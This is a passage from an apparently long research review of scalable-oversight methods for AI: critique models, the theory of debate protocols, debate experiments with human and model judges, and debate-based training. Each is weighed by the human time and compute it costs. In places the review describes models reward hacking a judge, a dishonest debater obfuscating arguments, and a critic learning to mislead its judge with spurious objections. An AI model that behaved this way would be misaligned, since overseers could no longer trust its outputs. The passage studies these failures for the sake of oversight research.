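CriticGPT also helped choose which answers people should recheck. From the answers that one labeller had called flawless, the team sent reviewers those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. The reviewers substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. When a second labeller checked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Rechecking therefore found serious problems far more often when the critic chose the answers. The comparison doesn't show that critiques made people four times as perceptive, because CriticGPT had already flagged the answers in the first group.

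#### Critiques of critiques

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding further levels makes judging easier still. Some participants answered exam questions, others compared two answers and gave a verdict, and others compared two of those verdicts. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%, while each person still took about 15 minutes.

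However, each top-level judgment rests on two answers and two critiques, so it uses about 74 minutes of human time. Five people answering separately would use about 73 minutes, and a majority vote among five was right 82% of the time. For about the same human time, top-level judgments were therefore nine percentage points more accurate than the vote in mathematics, but only about two points more accurate on civil-service exam questions.

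When a model writes all the lower levels, only the final judgment uses human time. On harder mathematics problems, people working alone were right 44% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 was right 63% of the time. People who saw two of the model's answers reached 69%. Adding critiques raised this to 70%, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 66%. People took between 21 and 25 minutes at every stage, so the last two levels used more compute for little or no benefit. But on an English reading test, accuracy at the three stages was 67%, 64% and 72%.

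Errors could also pass from level to level when no person was involved. When both of the answers they received were wrong, a smaller Qwen model found the right one only 1.1% of the time, and Gemma 2, another small model, 13.6% of the time. Adding further levels did not fix this. Stronger models might do better, but Wen and colleagues' result suggests that a second critique helps little if it comes from a model that makes the same mistakes.

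#### Recent results on time and accuracy

More help can also make reviewers less accurate. Shah and colleagues warn that a reviewer who receives a persuasive explanation may defer to it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences that people or an AI checked for factual accuracy. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people 75.1%. Letting people decide only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

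Showing those people the web evidence that the AI had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict did not clearly improve on unaided work, because people followed the AI when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the full output with the AI's confidence made them less accurate.

Human hours fell proportionally less than the number of sentences people had to rate. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, and at the 25.2 ratings per hour measured on the full set, people would need about 420 hours for all 1,918 sentences. The 280 uncertain sentences were harder, and raters with evidence managed 14.8 ratings per hour, so these sentences would take about 104 hours. People would therefore rate 15% of the sentences but spend 25% of the hours. The AI also checked every sentence 50 times to estimate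 its confidence, so saving human time required a good deal of compute.

AI assistance has saved reviewers time in at least one setting. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns rulings that courts make against people who do not respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers checked whether each case met a list of legal requirements. With an AI assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. Unlike open-ended fault-finding, this task has a fixed list of things to check, so finding more problems does not add work.

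The evidence that AI assistance improves human judgment is weaker in scientific peer review. The AI conference AAAI showed its reviewers AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), only 13.8% of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and 49.4% said it had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught.

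Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured such oversights by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all of them together caught 93. Spending more compute to run several critics can therefore catch more errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. Leike and colleagues also feared omissions, in their case from a list of things to check, and more critics of the same kind may not find them. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the results don't show how much time reviewers would need to check the systems' combined list.

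## Debate in theory: few human answers, much model computation

Amplification needs people to label many parts of a tree of questions. In debate, two competing models pick out a single path through such a tree for a person to judge. Theorists have used computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, to try to prove how little judging debate needs. In some of their results, each debate needs only one human answer. The models do far more work, which the first results did not count.

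### A limited judge and unlimited debaters

In the original 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues imagine two models debating where someone should go on vacation. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare beaches or prices. Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show where that is true.

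To find out what debate could achieve in principle, they replaced the person with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. Working alone, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If a model supplies a supporting statement, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. In a debate of two statements, the model defending an answer (the proposer) wins if

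there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, y comes from the opposing model (the challenger), and 1 means that H sides with the proposer. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

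For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). The proposer gives the total and the count for the lower half, which together fix the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the challenger says which. The proposer then splits that half the same way. After 40 splits, the models disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done about 40 subtractions and one test, instead of more than a trillion tests.

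This works only if the debaters know the exact count for every range. Irving and colleagues gave them unlimited computation and described the result as an analogy, since no real model could solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem therefore shows which questions a weak judge could settle, but not how much computation the debaters would need. The proposal would save human time by having a reward model judge most of the debates. Irving and colleagues expected this model to need less training data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

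### Counting the debaters' work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the work of both the judge and the debaters. They describe a task as a procedure M, such as a set of written instructions, that sometimes calls for human judgment. They treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers any query in one step and does not reveal how. Their Theorem 5.1 covers any class of yes-or-no questions that M can decide in T steps using S units of memory. For each such class there is a debate protocol with these costs:

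(O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1))

The first entry is the debaters' running time. The second is the running time of the verifier, which applies the rules of the debate and asks people questions. The third is the number of questions it asks. O(...) means at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets, so O(1) is a number that does not grow with the task. T and S usually increase with the length of the question. An honest debater with the running time in the first entry always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

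Log₂ T is about 10 for a task of 1,000 steps and about 20 for a task of a million. The longer task therefore takes each debater about 2,000 times as much work, but needs no more human answers. The protocol keeps halving the disputed computation, as in the prime example. The proposer states what M's memory contains at the halfway point, and the challenger picks the half it considers wrong. After about 20 rounds of the million-step task, a single step remains for the verifier to check, with a person's help if the step calls for judgment.

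#### Training and use

The debaters also need human judgments as they work through M, possibly at every step. The theorem does not count these, because the models predict what a person would say. In training, only the verifier's questions go to real people. When the model is in use, no questions go to people. The two models still debate, and the user relies on the proposer's output unless the challenger reports a flaw. In the 2018 proposal, the trained model can instead answer without a debate, which uses less compute per answer but gives up the challenger's check.

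*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post explaining the 2023 results, gives the example of a researcher who wants to combine existing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and recognizing a flaw takes judgment. If an expert needed 20 minutes for each of 600 studies, checking them all would take 200 hours. In the debate, the proposer predicts all 600 verdicts, the challenger disputes one, and a person spends 20 minutes on that study.

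People often disagree about such things, so the 2023 paper also has a version for noisy judgments. The proposer states the probability that a person would find a flaw, for instance 3/4. If the challenger disputes this, the verifier collects enough human answers to test it. The number of answers needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to these probabilities. If each probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of a given final result shifts by less than K percentage points.

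The theorem requires O(K²) human answers. The printed protocol uses 192 × d² × log 100, where d = 150K, so with K = 1 it needs about 20 million human answers about one disputed step. Mathematicians often choose constants for convenience, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. But the printed protocol tests the stated probability to within 1/600, and an ordinary opinion-poll calculation gives about 350,000 answers for that precision at 95% confidence. The number does not grow with task length if K stays fixed, but few developers could pay for that many answers.

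The noisy version also guarantees a correct verdict only 60% of the time. A majority vote over about 130 independent debates would raise this to 99%, but could require up to 130 times as many human answers.

### Reading 23 bits out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read from the question and the transcript to reach the right verdict every time. The paper returns to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computation, so its measure covers only the judge's reading.

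Their main tool is cross-examination, which the 2023 paper also uses. The proposer writes out every step of a computation, the challenger points to one step as an error, and the judge checks only that step. In the 2023 version, the participants can also question separate copies of each model that cannot see the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for a dishonest model to keep its story consistent. Questioning these copies takes extra model runs but no extra human time.

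To count the bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent the task as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate. The challenger either accepts them all or gives the address of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. This gives the bound

bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the transcript contains 1,048,576 claimed outputs. A gate's address takes 20 bits, because 20 bits can distinguish 2²⁰ gates. The judge reads one gate's address (20 bits), its claimed output (1 bit) and its two inputs (2 bits), for a total of 23 bits. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to what the judge reads and more than a million bits to what the proposer writes.

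In another protocol, the debaters take turns choosing which wire to follow from the circuit's output back to one of its inputs. The judge reads at most d + 1 bits, where d is the circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path. This suits shallow circuits, but for a circuit of depth 1,000 the limit would be 1,001 bits, regardless of its total number of gates.

Under any protocol, if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers this minimum by only three bits.

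The paper's general result is that every problem an efficient debate can decide needs a number of reads at most proportional to log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 reads, regardless of the problem's complexity. However, the constant of proportionality in their upper bound depends on the problem. If verifying the debate takes a circuit of n³ gates and n is 2²⁰ (about a million), the bound is 63 reads, which is about three times as many but still very few compared with the length of the transcript.

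### Errors that neither debater can find

Writing out every step may not be feasible. According to the post on the 2023 results, a model might solve a problem in far fewer steps than a person would need to follow the solution. Suppose a model takes 10,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 10,000. The full transcript would then have 100 million steps. In a recursive debate, the proposer would write out only its own 10,000 steps, the challenger would dispute one, and the proposer would expand that one, making a transcript of 20,000 steps.

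However, the challenger has to know which step to dispute. A dishonest proposer can exploit this by splitting an easy question into parts so hard that neither model can tell which part is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It came up in debate experiments in 2020 and also affects amplification.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the obfuscation problem with the product of two huge primes. The proposer claims that this number is prime. Both models can run a quick test showing that it is not, but the test does not reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. The proposer divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If it picks a true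 one, the rest of the debate is about that claim and the proposer wins.

If one claim in ten is false at every level, a challenger guessing at random will follow the error through six levels once in a million debates. The judge cannot let the challenger win just for insisting that there is a mistake somewhere, because the challenger could make the same objection to a long, correct argument. The problem does not arise in the 2018 theory, which assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who would find the factors. The 2023 protocols avoid it by limiting debates to arguments that the proposer can write out in full.

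### Estimating where the error might be

In the 2025 protocol, one model, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The second model, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true and no longer has to find the error. The prover then picks a sub-claim and labels its probability too high or too low. The two models repeat these steps on the chosen sub-claim until a person judges the last one.

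In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover cannot find the false claim either, it will probably choose a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another such round, the estimate is off by 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the error it exposes, so obfuscation earns it very little. Rewards grow each round, so an honest prover can make up for early losses when the estimator later contradicts itself or a person's verdict.

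Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading the code but can say which parts look doubtful and ask for tests. An honest programmer has to supply enough tests to make the program convincing, even if the reviewer is still unsure about any one test.

The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. The protocol rejects some correct arguments because their conclusions are too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. The definition of stability in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

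Stability reduces the number of debates needed in training. With q sub-claims at each of d levels, simple recursive debate takes on the order of q^d debates before the challenger catches one flaw. The new protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to give a useful training signal, and ρ can be much smaller than q. Since each debate ends with a human judgment, this saves human time as well as compute.

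But the debates can take a lot of computation. The bound on model calls for one debate is O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η²), where q is the number of sub-claims per level, n is the length of the question and η is the error allowed in the rewards. With three sub-claims per level, q × 2^(3q) is 1,536. With ten, it is about 11 billion. A trained estimator might need far fewer calls, but the theorem doesn't show how to train one. The proof that a good estimator exists uses a construction that needs the correct answers, and finding those would take an exponential amount of computation. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so mistakes on particular ones are still possible.

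### Testing how sensitive the argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the proposer lists 66 papers as supporting it, each a separate sub-claim. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 sub-claims are false. The challenger doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance of being false, slightly more than 1 in 4.

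If the proposer had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, a single mistake could overturn the conclusion, and checking one paper at random might find it only once in 50 tries. The protocol lets the challenger win outright by showing that an argument is this fragile. The measure of fragility is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ in the 2025 protocol. The challenger calculates it by giving each sub-claim a weight, making the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

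The challenger chooses a sub-claim at random according to these weights, and the proposer breaks it down in turn. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the top answer is false, the choice at each level has at least a 1 in 4 chance of leading to another false answer, so one run catches the error with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Repeating the protocol on the order of ρ^d log n times catches nearly every false answer. In this example, 191 runs give at least a 95% chance of catching one.

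This guarantee holds for every individual question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training more stable.

The new protocol still excludes many sound arguments. If a conclusion requires all 99 of its sub-claims to be true, as the steps of a mathematical proof usually must be, its sensitivity is 99. The 2025 paper suggests having models write such proofs in a language that a computer can check, and reserving debate for conclusions based on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

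#### The minimum number of queries

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches their protocol apart from the logarithmic factor. Suppose that every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that the questions at the leaves are all different, and that the debaters and judge can learn about human judgment only by querying it. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, the challenger and judge together need m queries, where

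m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

With ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 5% error rate, m is at least 58. People may need to give fewer answers than that, because m includes the challenger's queries, which a model can answer by predicting what a person would say. A footnote in the paper mentions that the 2023 protocol could handle the same tree with only one query by the judge, but the models would have to work through the whole tree.

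A developer can therefore choose between more human answers and more computation. Suppose that each human judgment takes 10 minutes at $50 an hour, and that the proposer writes 500 tokens per sub-claim at $10 per million. The costs for the three-level example are as follows, counting only the proposer's tokens:

| Method | Human judgments | Sub-claims written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check every leaf | 970,299 | 980,199 | about $8.1 million |
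| The challenger finds one disputed leaf in the full tree | 1 | 980,199 | about $4,900 |
| 191 runs of the sensitivity protocol | 191 | 56,727 | about $1,900 |

At these prices, 191 human judgments cost less than writing out the full tree. The single-judgment method would be cheaper if tokens cost less than about $3.40 per million, and it would be the better choice even at the higher price if reviewers were scarce enough. But it works only if the challenger can predict human answers well enough to find the wrong leaf.

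### From queries to hours

The total number of human answers also grows in proportion to the number of debates. If training used 31,000 questions, as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage did, one 10-minute judgment per question would take 5,167 hours. With 191 runs per question, and a judgment for each run, it would take almost a million hours. A reward model could make most of these judgments, as in the 2018 proposal, but its errors would become judging errors.

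Bits are an even less direct measure of human time. Of the 23 bits in the circuit example, 20 are an address that software could look up, and checking a gate against its two inputs takes no judgment either. An expert may need an hour to decide whether a study has a serious flaw, even though the answer is one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list queries about human values and debaters with limited computation as open problems.

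#### Unreliable judges

Most of these theorems also assume that the judge answers correctly. If a judge had a 1% chance of misreading each bit, the judge would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time. The noisy version of the 2023 protocol allows people's answers to vary but treats the typical answer as correct, so it cannot correct a mistake that most people share. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some queries.

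Wrong verdicts can do more damage in training than in a single debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* notes that earlier theory mostly assumes the debaters already know the judge's standards. In the paper's model, they must learn those standards from verdicts and never see the true answers. For every constant d greater than 1, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if all the verdicts are right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. The error rate in debate may never fall to the share of wrong verdicts, whereas in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, it can eventually fall to the share of wrong labels. The paper also describes problems that opposing debaters cannot learn at all but cooperating ones can learn with a constant number of mistakes.

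In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question the assumption that the two debaters are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They use a single model that must prove its answer to the verifier. If the result stays the same even when a share ε of the human answers is wrong, some of their protocols need only about 1/ε human queries, up to a constant factor. For ε = 1%, that is 100 times the constant. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier may have to check them all. Majority votes could make a result more robust, but they would use more human time.

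#### Rounds in sequence

Chen and colleagues count rounds of interaction separately from human queries and the verifier's running time. Rounds affect wall-clock time because they run one after another. For a task of a million steps, the 2023 halving protocol needs about 20 rounds. The noisy version needs one round per step, because the debaters randomly choose the predicted answers one at a time. At one second per round, a million rounds would take more than 11 days.

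The sensitivity protocol has only three rounds in the example, and its 191 runs can happen in parallel. The human part would take 10 minutes with 191 reviewers, or about 32 hours with one. Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols need more rounds as the circuit gets deeper. One uses a constant number of rounds, but it is secure only against a dishonest model with limited computation, whereas some of their slower protocols are secure even if the model's computation is unlimited.

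## Debate with real judges: accuracy gained for time and tokens spent

In theory, debate needs only one human answer because the judge checks a single disputed step. But in most experiments, judges have read a whole transcript and then decided which answer was right. Researchers have reported a lot about these judges' accuracy, less about how much they read, and very little about how long they took.

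### Debates about a story the judge has not read

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, to argue and judge. The questions were about science-fiction stories about 27,700 characters long. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. The judge decided when to stop, and lost a few points for each extra round. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend.

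In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used similar questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both debaters. Their judges were 21 trained people and several language models. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
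| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Models judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Michael and colleagues describe debates between people as 68% as long as consultancies, but that figure compares the number of rounds (2.7 to 4.0), and each round of debate contained more text. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy, so judges had only about 11% less to read. Stopping early also hurt accuracy, since in a quarter of the wrong verdicts on debates the judge had stopped after one round. These figures measure text rather than time, so they can't be used to calculate correct decisions per judge-hour. If the debaters' time counts, the debates used more human time than they saved, because two people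 worked from the full story so that a third didn't have to read it. However, the human debaters were standing in for future models that argue better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

Khan and colleagues' judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments at $35 an hour, which is at least 9.3 minutes and $5.40 per judgment. At 9.3 minutes each, 100 debates take 15.4 hours and produce 28 more correct answers than unaided guessing, or about 1.8 per judge-hour. This figure is rough because the hours cover both debates and consultancies, and the unaided score comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. If a consultancy took as long to judge as a debate, switching to debate would add 10 correct answers per 100 without adding judging time.

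The judge could also have read the story. The median story is about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,250 words, which would take 21 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the story to answer at least 89% of questions correctly. Debate came close to that accuracy in less than half the time. But someone who has read a story can answer several questions about it, so with three questions per story, reading it once would take less time than judging three debates.

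Extra judges added much less accuracy per hour. Pooling up to six people's verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Five more judgments per question would take 77 hours per 100 questions, or 8 to 11 hours for each additional correct answer. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds did not improve accuracy, and each new round took 30 to 60 seconds to generate.

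The debaters' writing was cheap by comparison. For each of the six arguments in a debate, the system chose from 16 versions and generated three candidates for each version, or 288 candidates per debate. At about 100 words each, that is roughly 38,000 tokens, which would cost about 40 cents at $10 per million tokens. Reading the story, reasoning privately and scoring the candidates would add to that cost.

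### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only language models as judges and extended the test to nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On these tasks, debate gave better results than consultancy or no help for all but the weakest judge, but judges did best when given the article.

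In the other six tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy, but judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone. On the text-only tasks, the weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better without the debate. Because no people judged, the experiment did not measure human time.

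Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because it makes the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions a stronger baseline, double consultancy, from research on trained debaters. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate one-sided argument for each answer.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not force the debaters to take opposing positions. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the solution. In consultancy, only the proposer argued. The judge could see the problem and the solution in both cases, so the debaters' only advantage over the judge was skill.

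The judge's accuracy was measured with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised it by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five model pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked far less once a critic was involved. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking on a small labelled set before paying for debates.

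Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one, and Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. When the judge is a model, a developer can probably drop the later rounds to save tokens and time. The evidence for human judges is less clear, because Michael and colleagues' judges made mistakes when they stopped after one round.

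### People judging unfamiliar and disputed claims

Judges in the story experiments had no reason to favour either answer at the start. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had opinions. Its judges could not see the scientific articles behind the claims, so they relied on what the AI debaters or advisers told them.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no private source. The claims concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up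 to 100 words. The study collected 507 decisions, each from a different person recruited online.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, and some of its gain could have come from people losing confidence in a false belief and then guessing. It still finished nine points above the consultancy group.

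These results give only a range for the gain per judge-hour. A full transcript has 600 words, which takes 2.4 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Debate produced about four extra correct decisions per hour if people spent no longer than that, and about one if they took 9.3 minutes, as Khan and colleagues' judges did.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups do better. Combining the verdicts of several judges, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy after debate, the highest human accuracy in the study. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups of two to four people talked for 3 to 10 minutes and 62.2% after. With three people and the coordinator who ran the session, each discussion used 12 to 40 minutes of human time in total. A developer with several judges should therefore have them vote separately.

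Keeping only the judgments in which people were at least 85% confident raised accuracy to 75%, but only 27.6% of judgments met that standard. The rest would need another form of review.

Language models gained less from the same debates. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with models to save time could therefore lose the benefit of the debate.

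### Training models by debate

All the experiments described so far used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to produce the reward during training. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. As with reward models, the model being trained can exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

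The training process had these steps:

1. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved a mathematics problem.
2. The same model, with different instructions, wrote a critique of the solution.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the exchange eight times.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed close to that for many more training steps. Training on rewards from an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the checker.

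Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. If accuracy peaks and then falls, a developer needs reliable labels to know when to stop, and on tasks without an answer checker, people would have to provide those labels. Debate could therefore reduce the need for human judgment by making the stopping point matter less.

But it took longer to reach its peak. Only half of each training batch was used to teach the model to solve problems, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking set in faster, but spending more compute on an extra round of debate compensated for this.

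The method also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training raised accuracy, but the critic also learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

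### Spending the same compute on votes or a better judge

A debate uses several model calls, so comparing it with a single answer is unfair. An equal-compute test might compare a nine-call debate with the most common answer from nine independent calls.

Most tests of this kind use multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a question and settle on an answer without a judge. They show whether discussion leads to better answers, not whether it helps an overseer recognize one.

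*Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting accounts for most of the improvement that earlier work credited to discussion. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beats voting only slightly on average, because many gains and losses cancel out.

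*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) measured time and tokens as well. Three small models debating for three rounds beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, but did no better than a vote among nine samples. The debate took 1.6 times as long as the vote and used 3.4 times as many tokens. Both methods wrote about the same amount of text, but the debaters had to reread each other's arguments in every round, while the nine samples could run in parallel.

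*MADIAVE* (2025) compared debate with voting at inferring product attributes that a listing doesn't state outright. With ten calls to GPT-4o for each method, debate was right 87.9% of the time and voting 86.7%, compared with 85.7% for a single answer. If the debaters reread each other's arguments here too, debate used more tokens per call, and giving both methods the same number of tokens would have allowed more votes.

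The money could also go to a stronger judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time before seeing any debate, while GPT-5.2 reached 90.4% after reading one. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Flash would have helped more than adding the debate, although the comparison does not adjust for the two models' prices.

Voting can also make debate more accurate. Khan and colleagues gained four percentage points of accuracy by having GPT-4 Turbo judge each debate three times and taking the majority verdict, but further votes added nothing. With consultancy, repeated votes slightly reduced accuracy. Voting also doesn't correct errors that most of the votes share. In the 2026 training experiment, the judge voted eight times on every solution even when there was no critic, and the solver still learned to exploit it.

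### What the hidden story represents

Sceptics of these results argue that debate helps mainly when the debaters have information the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues' own tests support this. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself with no information hidden from it, it did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten benchmarks. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from GPT-4's debates on general-knowledge questions. In another test on the hidden stories, model judges were more accurate when they saw only the debaters' quotations than when they also saw the arguments, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding the right passages.

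If this explanation is right, debate saves human time the way a good search tool does. The saving is the time spent reading the source minus the time spent judging the debate, or about 12 minutes per question for Khan and colleagues' stories. It grows with the length of the source and shrinks when one reading can answer many questions. For a short mathematics problem or a small piece of code, the judge has to read the material anyway, so a debate adds reading time and is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy enough to justify that time.

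Defenders of debate reply that the hidden story stands in for a gap in skill or knowledge, which is hard to create in a laboratory while models are not far ahead of people. Someone who lacks the skill to evaluate an answer can't make up for it by reading the source. Without debate, an expert would have to judge the answer, so debate saves expert hours even if the non-expert spends longer on each judgment.

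Elasky and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this reply because their critics helped through skill alone, but their judges were models. Carro and colleagues tested human judges and didn't hide a source from them, although the debaters still knew facts that the judges didn't. After a debate, single judges were wrong in 42 of 100 cases, and even the best method of combining judges was wrong in 35. Few developers could accept such inaccurate labels in place of an expert's, however little time the labels took.

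## Active learning: fewer labels for more sampling and more rounds

Active learning selects which outputs people judge, so that the model learns more from each label. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that fewer than 20,000 comparisons chosen this way trained a language model as well as 200,000 collected in the usual way. But the system chose comparisons 64 at a time and had to learn from each batch before choosing the next, so it needed many more rounds of labeling.

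### Four ways to collect comparisons

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and each prompt received one label, a choice between two answers. They compared four methods:

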